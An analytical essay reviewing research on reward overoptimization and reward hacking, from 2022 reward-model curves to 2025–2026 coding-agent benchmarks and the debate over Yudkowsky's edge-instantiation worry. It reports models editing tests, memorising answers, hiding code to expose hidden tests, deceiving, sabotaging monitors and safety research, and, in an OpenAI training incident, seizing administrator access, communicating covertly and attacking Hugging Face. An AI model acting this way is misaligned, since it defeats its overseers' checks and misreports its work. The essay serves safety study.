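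The researchers tested nine proxies, each with one of three kinds of flaw. A misweighted proxy counts the right things in the wrong proportions. An ontological error replaces the goal with a different measure of the same idea, such as average speed in place of commuting time. A scope error measures the right thing in too small an area, such as only the road near a junction. They then varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

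| Task | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell? | Abruptly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | Misweighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Penalizes harm to health too little | Misweighting | No | No |
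| COVID | Ignores political cost | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Gives smooth movement too little weight | Misweighting | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | Ontological | No | No |
| Insulin | Rewards low medical risk instead of low cost | Ontological | Yes | No |

In one of the abrupt cases, the agent controlled a car joining a highway, and the proxy was the average speed of all the cars. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars already on the highway then kept their speed, which raised the average speed, but the passengers on the ramp were stuck and the average commute grew longer. Pan and colleagues call this kind of abrupt change a phase transition.

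The insulin agents' performance declined gradually as they got larger. Larger agents prevented more emergencies but gave more insulin. An emergency visit cost about $1,350 and a unit of insulin $0.32, so preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 extra units. The larger agents gave so much extra insulin that their treatment still cost more overall.

Training time and the precision of the agent's actions mattered as well as network size. When the researchers trained a Riverraid agent for longer on the proxy that gave smooth movement too little weight, true reward rose and then fell, although it had not fallen as networks grew under the same proxy. In one traffic task, giving the agent finer control over its acceleration lowered the true reward while the proxy hardly changed.

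This is the clearest evidence for late onset, but it comes from small networks in simulators. The researchers also compared trained agents at a limited number of sizes, so a steep slope between two sizes could look like a jump. The change in behavior is harder to attribute to the gaps between sizes, because stopping on the ramp is a different plan from merging badly.

### How can a sudden drop fit a smooth curve?

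A KL curve tracks one policy as optimization gets stronger, whereas Pan and colleagues compared different agents after training. Gans's three-answer example shows how quality can decline gradually in one kind of plot and abruptly in the other.

Suppose a weak policy can write only the good answer A and the mediocre answer B, and initially writes each half the time. Under the strongest optimization it always writes A, with a proxy reward of 0.62, a true quality of 0.90 and a KL divergence of 0.69 nats. A more capable policy can also write C, the bad answer with the highest proxy reward, and initially does so 2 percent of the time. Under the strongest optimization it always writes C, with a proxy reward of 0.64, a true quality of 0.40 and a KL divergence of 3.91 nats.

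Switching from the weak policy to the capable one therefore cuts final quality by more than half in a single step. But if an engineer slowly increases the pressure on the capable policy, its quality rises to about 0.86 and then declines smoothly.

The weak policy's curve never turns down, so an engineer who measured all of it would conclude that the proxy was safe under any amount of optimization, which would be wrong for the next model. A smooth curve is therefore good evidence about the system that produced it, but it is good evidence about other systems only if they have similar options. In the 2022 experiment, a policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL, perhaps because both policies could write similar answers.

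Measuring the distance between policies may not reveal the jump either. Pan and colleagues tested a detector meant to identify agents with low true reward by comparing each agent's action probabilities with those of one trusted agent, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence (an average of two KL divergences). They scored it by how often it ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50 percent. It scored 88.9 percent on one traffic task, but only 52.7 percent when the proxy was average speed and 45.2 percent on the COVID task. Two other detectors did better on some tasks, but each fell below 60 percent on at least one.

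### Coding agents that cheat on tests

Developers often judge a coding agent by whether its program passes automated tests, so the pass rate is the proxy. An agent that can edit files can sometimes change the tests as well as the program. The language models in the 2022 experiment could only write text for a reward model to score.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured this kind of cheating by altering tests to contradict the written instructions. One altered test expected 3 where the instructions implied 2. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and not to modify the tests, so any model that passed must have cheated. GPT-5, then a leading model, passed 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks based on real software projects, but only 2.9 percent of a similar set based on short programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote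 programs that recognized a particular test, or redefined "equals" to make every comparison true.

Cheating rates depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On impossible puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loose prompt and 1 percent of the time under a strict one that told it to stop and report flawed tests. Letting models stop and ask for human help cut GPT-5's cheating rate on software tasks with contradictory tests from 54 to 9 percent, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less.

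Prompts that discourage reward hacking do not always work so well. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that the model in one test reward hacked 80 percent of the time, both with the original prompt and with "Please do not cheat." The rate rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked the model to use only methods that the task's designer likely intended.

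*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) collects results for 2026 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* adds a figure from METR. The rates below have different denominators, so they can't be read as a trend.

| What the researchers counted | Rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts by Claude Opus 4.6 on early tasks from a coding benchmark in which it tried to hack the reward | About 80% | METR, in Rogero |
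| Successful solutions by Claude Opus 4.8 on a coding benchmark that retrieved a known answer | 63% | Cursor, a maker of coding software, in Rogero |
| Successful runs on METR's hardest tasks that involved cheating | 16% | METR, in Secure AI Now |
| Real coding transcripts with severe cheating, such as false claims of success | Nearly 2% | Transluce, a research group, in Rogero |

### Does cheating increase with capability?

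Rogero concludes that the results are mixed. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more, but newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger models did better.

SpecBench contains 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can see and run tests of individual features, but not the hidden tests, which combine those features. For a database, the visible tests might check sorting and grouping separately, while a hidden test checks them together. Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, so SpecBench measures reward hacking as the visible pass rate minus the hidden one.

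This gap tended to be larger on larger projects. Its 90th percentile rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code size, although size explained only 21 percent of the variation. The worst gap was 21 points on projects under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects over 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the visible tests.

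Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as hacking. But an agent that tried to build the full system and made mistakes would also pass the simple tests and fail the complicated ones. The larger gaps of weaker models could come from hacking or from such mistakes.

ImpossibleBench and SpecBench results may also differ because the benchmarks allow different ways to pass. A model can pass ImpossibleBench's impossible tasks only by cheating, so extra skill can only help it cheat. In SpecBench, an agent can pass by building a working system, and extra skill makes that easier. Rogero reports that on another benchmark, models that did not hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. If that pattern is general, cheating will appear whenever people set tasks near the limit of what a model can do properly, rather than steadily rising or falling as models improve. Those are also the tasks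 for which people most want to use new models.

### When cheating changes the measured ability

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes half the time. It counts a gain as cheating if the model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

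| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these numbers robust. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It adds that prompts and task wording may affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

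*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes a second case, in which OpenAI's agents worked together for days in July to trick a scorer into accepting cheats. Greenblatt investigated the case with METR.

Models can therefore now do what the 2022 models could not. But it is unknown whether the laws have broken down, because the later gold-model experiments in this area have used small policies that could only write answers.

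METR finds it partly reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. This is close to Yudkowsky's 2003 suggestion that an AI might behave well until it could win. It also makes a falling rate of detected cheating hard for engineers to interpret, since models could be cheating less or hiding it better.

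### Hacking that spreads to other tasks

A flaw in one training task can also affect behavior outside that task. In 2025 Anthropic studied models that had learned to hack rewards in the coding environments it used for real training. According to Rogero's summary, learning to hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. Later training on human feedback removed the misbehavior from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

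An engineer who tested only the chats would have seen a well-behaved model. This resembles late onset, although the kind of task changed, not the model's capability. Qi, Wright and colleagues report a similar pattern in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, where the starting model never carried out unauthorized cyberattacks before it learned to hack rewards. They expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter.

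Some of these changes are gradual. Rogero also describes work by OpenAI and Apollo Research on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. When human instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences, o3 increasingly followed the grader as training went on.

### What the agent studies do not measure

The 2022 curves relied on a known gold reward, a measured amount of optimization and a formula fitted to the results. The agent studies have at most some of these.

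| Study | Measure of true quality | What varied | Fitted form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Score from the gold model | KL divergence | A formula for each optimization method |
| Pan and colleagues | True reward written by the researchers | Network size, training time and other abilities | None |
| Zhong and colleagues | Any pass counts as cheating | Model, prompt and access to tests | None |
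| Zhao and colleagues | Hidden tests | Project size, model and length of search | A line relating the gap to the logarithm of project size |
| METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating that METR detected | Rule for scoring cheating | None for cheating |

The reward hacking measured in METR's 2025 report depends heavily on how it was detected. On some tasks, METR staff looked for suspiciously high scores and read those runs by hand. On tasks with a maximum score of 1, where a high score is not suspicious in itself, they used another model to flag suspicious runs. Both methods raised many false alarms. A gold model, by contrast, scores every answer in the same way.

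SpecBench comes closest to a curve, because it tracked the gap between visible and hidden scores as agents kept revising their programs. More search did not remove the gap, and the largest gaps often grew. But the gap also widens if the visible score rises while the hidden score stays flat, so this doesn't show that true quality peaked and fell. No single search method consistently made the problem worse. Always keeping the program with the best visible score, which resembles best-of-n sampling, gave the largest gap for one coding agent, while another agent did worse with a branching search.

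### Do the curves and the cheating have one cause?

Wang, Tian and colleagues argue in their April 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that more capable systems still degrade smoothly. Under their Proxy Compression Hypothesis, human goals depend on many features, such as truthfulness, tone and safety, but training reduces these goals to a simple score. Very different behaviors can therefore earn the same reward, such as a valid proof and an invented one that both reach the correct answer. Strong optimization moves the policy towards whichever behavior earns the score most easily. When engineers repair the evaluator, the policy adapts to the repaired version.

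On this account, a model first exploits surface features such as length, then makes up reasoning, then manipulates its judge, and finally tampers with the tests or tools around it. Wang, Tian and colleagues also describe a "critical phase transition" at which a model stops learning separate tricks and acquires a general strategy for gaming evaluators.

The hypothesis explains some of the evidence well. In SpecBench, a program that memorizes the visible tests can earn the same score as a working database, and may be easier to write. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, as you would expect if cheating depends on access to the flawed proxy.

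But reducing values to one number is not itself the flaw, because the true reward is also a single number and can also give different answers the same score. In Gans's example, the reward model gives all three answers different scores, and the damage comes from a wrong weight. The survey calls overoptimization "a structural guarantee" when people optimize compressed objectives, yet four of the nine flawed proxies in Pan and colleagues' simulators caused no fall in true reward as the agents grew.

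The proposed order of escalation also fits the evidence poorly. Wang, Tian and colleagues treat tampering with tests as the limit of what stronger optimization produces, but in ImpossibleBench it was the crudest method. On one set of tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open coding model, edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their classified cheating, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of tricks.

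The effect of prompts is even harder to explain with a single cause. GPT-5's cheating rate on the same flawed tests fell from 92 to 1 percent when only the instructions changed. Rogero describes a similar effect during training, where telling a model that reward hacking is acceptable reduces the spread of other bad behavior, though researchers don't understand why very well. What a model learns from a flawed proxy seems to depend partly on how it interprets the task, which neither KL divergence nor the 2022 formulas include.

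The overoptimization curves and the cheating probably both start with a proxy that sometimes scores worse work higher. The evidence that one continuous process leads from padded answers to tampering is much weaker, and the survey doesn't measure the threshold at which the supposed transition occurs. Researchers could look for that threshold by training coding agents of several sizes on SpecBench's visible tests while recording KL divergence and the hidden score. If the hidden score fell suddenly in larger agents at a KL where smaller ones were still improving, that would be the late onset Yudkowsky predicted.

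## Did the curves confirm the classical worry, soften it or change its subject?

People who accept the measurements disagree about what they mean for edge instantiation. Some see the classical prediction coming true on a small scale, while others are reassured by how gradual the decline was. Still others think the experiments studied a different kind of system from the one Yudkowsky warned about, in which case the curves could neither confirm nor refute his warning.

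### The case that the curves confirmed it

Yudkowsky predicted that a system pushed hard towards a flawed score would sacrifice what the score stood for, and Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall in every setting they tried. Stiennon and colleagues also published strange overoptimized summaries, which contained tripled question marks and the phrase "pls halp". Yudkowsky had written that early cases might be mild, so a modest loss in a weak system also fits his account.

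He applied the argument to human feedback in item 20 of his *List of Lethalities* (2022). He argued that human raters make regular, predictable errors, so a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximized their ratings would kill them. Eli Tyre questioned the alignment researcher John Wentworth about this claim in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre accepted that a reward model would be wrong in some places and that people would lose value there, but he didn't see why a model that was slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic.

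Wentworth answered that the errors are not slight everywhere. He thinks that in many situations people's ratings are spectacularly far from what they want. An approximation that is roughly right in every case does no harm, but optimization will find the cases where it is badly wrong. One of his milder, everyday examples is a theme park, where he may spend 95 percent of his time in lines but remember a day that is only about 30 percent lines. A system that maximized remembered enjoyment would presumably give little weight to the time spent in lines.

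Tyre offered a counterexample from his own life. At 20 he tried to maximize the pages he read per day and drifted to lighter books. Those books had been there all along and his measure had always overrated them, so he had not entered unfamiliar territory. His case is much closer to Gans's answer C than to a galaxy of tiny smiles.

In the comments, a reader who had proved theorems on the subject objected that a proxy need not be accurate everywhere if extremely good outcomes are more common than extremely large errors. Another commenter replied that writing a score as true value plus error assumes that every score contains some true value. You can subtract any two unrelated functions and call the difference an error, but where one of them reaches its maximum, the difference will probably be large too, so the error can't be independent of them. The theorems of Kwa and colleagues on light-tailed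 errors are therefore reassuring only if you already believe that the proxy contains the goal.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute bases its recent case on incidents rather than reward-model curves. Rogero describes a progression from simple exploits to deliberate cheating and then to coordinated cyberattacks, and concludes that nobody has found a remedy that holds up as capabilities grow. One of his cases resembles the nearest unblocked strategy problem. For more than two months, models in training at OpenAI exploited an internal software system, at first to pass messages to one another. After the system crashed in early July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the administrator access the models had gained, patched the holes and continued training. Days later the models found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards attacked Hugging Face.

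That incident is better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than the curves are. Goodhart's law was decades old by 2022, and someone who knew about click-bait but had never heard of edge instantiation would have predicted that gold reward would rise and then fall. To confirm the more specific theory, a result should be one that Goodhart's law doesn't predict, such as a repair that works until the system improves and then fails in a related way. The patched software system comes close, but it is one case, and OpenAI fixed particular holes without changing what the training rewarded.

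### The case that they softened it

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) is a dialogue by Zack Davis between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current methods, and Doomimir, who is not. Simplicia complains that pessimists rely on philosophy for questions that experiments can settle. One of her examples is a small network trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 7 plus 6 is 1 on a twelve-hour clock. The network learns to place the numbers on a circle and then gets the remaining sums right. There are far more ways to fit the training sums and fail on the rest than to get them all right, so someone arguing from counting would have predicted failure.

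She makes the same kind of argument about rater errors. Neural networks can learn to recognize handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one. She therefore asks why biased human ratings should lead to anything worse than a small drop in performance.

The network can still learn the digits because the correct label remains the most common one. If an image's twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets about two, and the one correct label brings the right digit to about three. But if labelers consistently write "1" for a certain style of 7, the most common label for that style is wrong, and more data only makes the network more confident in it. Yudkowsky's item 20 is about consistent errors like this, so the experiment on noisy labels doesn't bear on it directly.

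Even a consistent mistake does little harm if the images arrive at random. If one image in 1,000 shows that style of 7, the mistake affects 0.1 percent of images. But suppose someone pays more for images that the network more confidently calls a 1, and this style of 7 scores highest. People who want the money will soon submit only that style. Simplicia is right about average performance, but Yudkowsky is making a claim about performance under selection.

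A hopeful reader of the 2022 results can accept all this and still point out that selection did its damage gradually, so engineers can measure quality as they go and stop when it peaks. The fitted formulas show how precise they have to be. If f is the distance travelled as a multiple of the distance to the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is f(2 − f) for best-of-n sampling and f(1 − log f) for reinforcement learning.

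| Distance, as a multiple of the peak distance | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 85% |
| 0.75 | 94% | 97% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 0% | 61% |

Stopping at half the peak distance gives up fairly little of the gain, much less than going to twice the peak distance. So someone who knows the peak only to within a factor of two should stop early.

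The alignment researcher Quintin Pope gives an even simpler prescription in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023): "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions." One reader answered that this assumes developers are trying to build an aligned system. Even developers who are trying have to recognize the bad actions. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after training than before, so an engineer who watched approval ratings would have seen no peak at which to stop.

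Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. Which kind of Goodhart effect occurs depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, and working out that distribution requires a formula for the true goal, which nobody has. They therefore regard actively harmful optimization as a plausible default for general-purpose systems. They propose stopping optimization early, with a safety margin, or limiting the size of the model.

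This is nearly the same advice as stopping at the peak. The disagreement is about how to choose the margin. Maier and colleagues go too far if they mean that a goal without a formula can't be measured. Labelers in the summarization project had no formula for a good summary, yet their preferences showed where quality began to fall. The argument is stronger for tasks that people can't judge, and for errors so rare that no practical sample would contain one. It is also stronger for the next system, because a margin chosen for one model may be wrong for a more capable one, as it would have been for the simulated agents of Pan and colleagues.

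In Davis's dialogue, Doomimir makes a similar point about a video game. Researchers trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, and it learned to go right even when the coin was elsewhere. Simplicia replies that moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes is enough to fix this. Doomimir asks whether she could have identified the failure beforehand, which he says would be necessary with a powerful system.

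Another reason for hope is that a proxy can diverge from the goal harmlessly. Suppose the two are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9. The answer with the highest proxy reward out of 60,000 will score about 4.3 standard deviations above average, and its true quality will average about 3.8. It probably isn't the best answer, but it is an excellent one. Whether the goal keeps rising at extreme proxy scores depends on why the two are correlated. If a common cause makes a model both helpful and honest, then rewarding helpfulness may also improve its honesty.

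There is evidence that such traits occur together. In the Anthropic experiments that Rogero summarizes, models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also became more deceptive elsewhere. So the link between traits can spread a bad habit as easily as a good one.

### The case that they changed the subject

In Yudkowsky's cauldron story, the agent holds a goal. It considers plans, predicts the result of each, and carries out the one that scores highest. The reward in RLHF plays a different role. Suppose the policy π answers a prompt x with y, and the reward model gives that answer a score r. The simplest form of reinforcement learning then changes the policy's parameters θ as follows:

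θ ← θ + η · (r − b) · ∇ log π(y|x)

Here η is a small step size, b is a typical score, and ∇ log π(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. Answers that score above b become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely. The training algorithm uses r to set how far the parameters move. The policy never receives r as an input, and r is not used after training ends.

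In Gans's example, an agent whose goal was the proxy would immediately choose C, the bad answer with the highest proxy reward. But if a policy initially gives C with a probability of one in a billion and is trained on a million sampled answers, the chance that C ever appears is about 0.1 percent, unless something makes it more likely during training. If C doesn't appear, no update rewards it, and the policy ends up giving A, the good answer.

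Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made this point in the title of his 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*. In a related argument, he opposed designing agents to search for the plan an evaluator grades highest, because a strong search will find plans that fool the evaluator. He preferred an agent that values the intended thing and so has no reason to fool its own judgment.

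The example's weak point is the phrase "unless something makes C likelier along the way". A neural network uses the same parameters for every answer, so rewarding one long-winded reply also makes other long-winded replies likelier. Training can approach a rare behavior through a series of less rare ones, each slightly better rewarded than the last. Lambert's RLHF Book describes reinforcement learning as a very strong optimizer that extracts all the available reward from an environment. If it does, the policy could arrive at C without having a high score as a goal.

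Wentworth expects a capable policy to learn a concept of human happiness easily, even without labeled examples, and to use it to understand the world. But he expects training to make the rating process, not happiness, the target the policy uses when it plans, because whenever ratings and happiness differ in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. If raters knew everything, the two would never differ, and training would not favor either target.

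Wentworth then imagines such a system deployed in the world. If its concept of the rating process is a person looking at snapshots from certain places, it will perfect what a camera there would see, regardless of what happens elsewhere. If the concept is the raters themselves, it might lock them into mechanical suits that press the thumbs-up button. Tyre objected that developers would penalize that behavior in simulation. Wentworth replied that a system which understood its own training would know that the simulated raters' ratings didn't count. It would correctly conclude that attacking them would earn a bad rating from the real raters, while attacking the real raters would earn a good one. It would need no long-term plan to deceive anyone.

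Tyre was not fully convinced. He suggested that early in training a system has no clear model of its raters, and "don't hurt people" is a simpler lesson to learn. His own hope depends on the system generalizing neither too little nor too much. If it generalized too little, it might learn not to stab people with a pine-handled knife without learning that the same applies to a birch-handled one. If it generalized too much, it would treat every example as evidence about what raters reward. He was encouraged by the human desire for status, which evolution somehow instilled and which still guides people in careers that didn't exist in prehistory.

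Anthropic has built a model with roughly the motive that Wentworth describes. Its researchers gave a language model documents describing 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. In a 2025 replication, they described the model as having "internalized its misaligned objective". This shows that a policy can pursue what it believes a reward model scores highly, even through behavior that training didn't reward. It doesn't show that ordinary training has this effect, since the researchers set out to produce it. A reply under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* also calls the settings unrealistic, because they made the training abnormally easy to game.

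Evidence from coding agents is less artificial. METR found that models which cheated on its tasks knew that users wouldn't approve, and disavowed the cheating when asked. This suggests that a model can know a goal without pursuing it, a distinction Wentworth and Bostrom both make.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* bears on this dispute in a way that its conclusion doesn't fully reflect. Maier and colleagues first challenge the assumption that training produces a system that satisfies its stated objective. They split the shortfall into three errors: the network may be unable to represent the best solution, the training data are only a sample of the situations it will meet, and the training algorithm stops before it finds the best solution available. In practice none of these errors is zero, so the trained system almost certainly isn't the true optimum for its objective.

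If so, the system also isn't at the maximum of its proxy, so an argument about what lies at that maximum doesn't apply to it directly. Maier and colleagues connect the argument to the system by assuming that continued optimization keeps concentrating on the systems with the highest proxy reward, and that capable agents will resist correction because doing so helps with almost any goal. Their conclusion that people will lose control depends mainly on the second assumption, and the 2022 curves provide no evidence about it.

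### Theory and experiment on four points

The table sets Yudkowsky's agent beside the systems in the 2022 experiments and the coding agents of the last two years.

| | Yudkowsky's maximizer | The 2022 experiments | Coding agents in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is optimized | A goal that the agent holds, covering outcomes in the world | A reward model's score for one written answer | Test results and other scores for finished work |
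| Over which options | Any plan the agent can think of | Texts that the policy can write | Text and actions on a computer, sometimes including the tests themselves |
| From which starting point | None specified | A policy trained to imitate people | A policy that learned from human text and was then trained on many tasks |
| Who searches | The agent, while deciding what to do | The sampler or the training algorithm | The training algorithm, and the agent as it works |

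The classical theory and the reward-model experiments differ less in what is optimized than the cauldron story suggests. Hibbard's proposal, the original target of Yudkowsky's criticism, already relied on a learned reward, so the theory dealt with learned rewards as well as goals that someone had written down.

The range of options a policy has matters more than the shape of the curve. The 2022 policies could only write text, which limited the damage they could do whatever the curve looked like. Agents that can use a network have far more options, and some have attacked a company to get a better score.

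The curves rise at first because of where the policy starts. A policy that begins by imitating people already does mostly sensible things, so mild optimization pressure picks out the better ones. Yudkowsky's maximizer doesn't start from human behavior, and developers could build agents that don't either. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* criticizes a proposal to let agents learn from signals in the world instead of from human data. Training of that kind would do less to keep an agent close to what a person would do.

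In best-of-n sampling, the search takes place entirely outside the policy, which generates its 60,000 answers without information about the later selection. Coding agents do part of the searching themselves. In a benchmark that Rogero cites, 72 percent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit written rationale for the exploit. But an agent that looks for a way to pass its current test is still far from one that plans for the whole world. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* observes that today's systems generally don't try to influence things beyond their assigned task. A reader disputes this, citing the behavior of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

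### Which disagreements are about facts?

The right evidence would settle some of these disputes. Wentworth and Turner disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a capable policy the goal of earning high ratings, and researchers could test this by checking what such policies do when ratings and intentions conflict in unfamiliar settings. OpenAI's o3 increasingly favored its grader over human instructions as training went on, which gives Wentworth's view some support. Evidence could also show whether the peak measured in one system predicts the peak in a more capable one, and whether people can still recognize good work when the optimized system is better at the task than they are.

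Other disputes are about what the worry was. People who take it to be that imperfect proxies eventually do harm will say the curves confirmed it. If the worry was that a powerful agent would wreck the world by pursuing a slightly wrong goal, the curves give almost no evidence either way, because the experiments didn't include such an agent. Both readings have some basis in Yudkowsky's page on edge instantiation, which moves from small examples to disasters involving advanced agents without marking the shift.

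People can easily talk past each other about item 20. Wentworth points out that it is compatible with a training method that simply works, in which developers show a system many examples of happy and unhappy people, ask for more of the happy kind, and get it. Yudkowsky doesn't expect this, but item 20 covers only what would follow if a system did maximize its ratings. Turner's argument is about whether training produces such a system, so it and item 20 could both be right.

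Davis's characters run into a similar problem. When Simplicia cites GPT-4's good behavior, Doomimir answers that he never claimed GPT-4 was deceiving anyone, and that endpoints are easier to predict than the path to them, so no measurement of a current system could refute his position. But when she asks if he means only an ultimate superintelligence, he says the trouble starts "significantly before that." This is a factual claim, but he gives no date or level of ability at which anyone could check it.

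One commenter on the Tyre and Wentworth exchange wrote that Turner's arguments make a lot of sense for systems built like ChatGPT, which mostly imitate people and then receive feedback on their actions. He thought the arguments fail for designs that discover and use a lot of new information on their own. If he is right, the two sides disagree more about which kind of system developers will build than about the curves.
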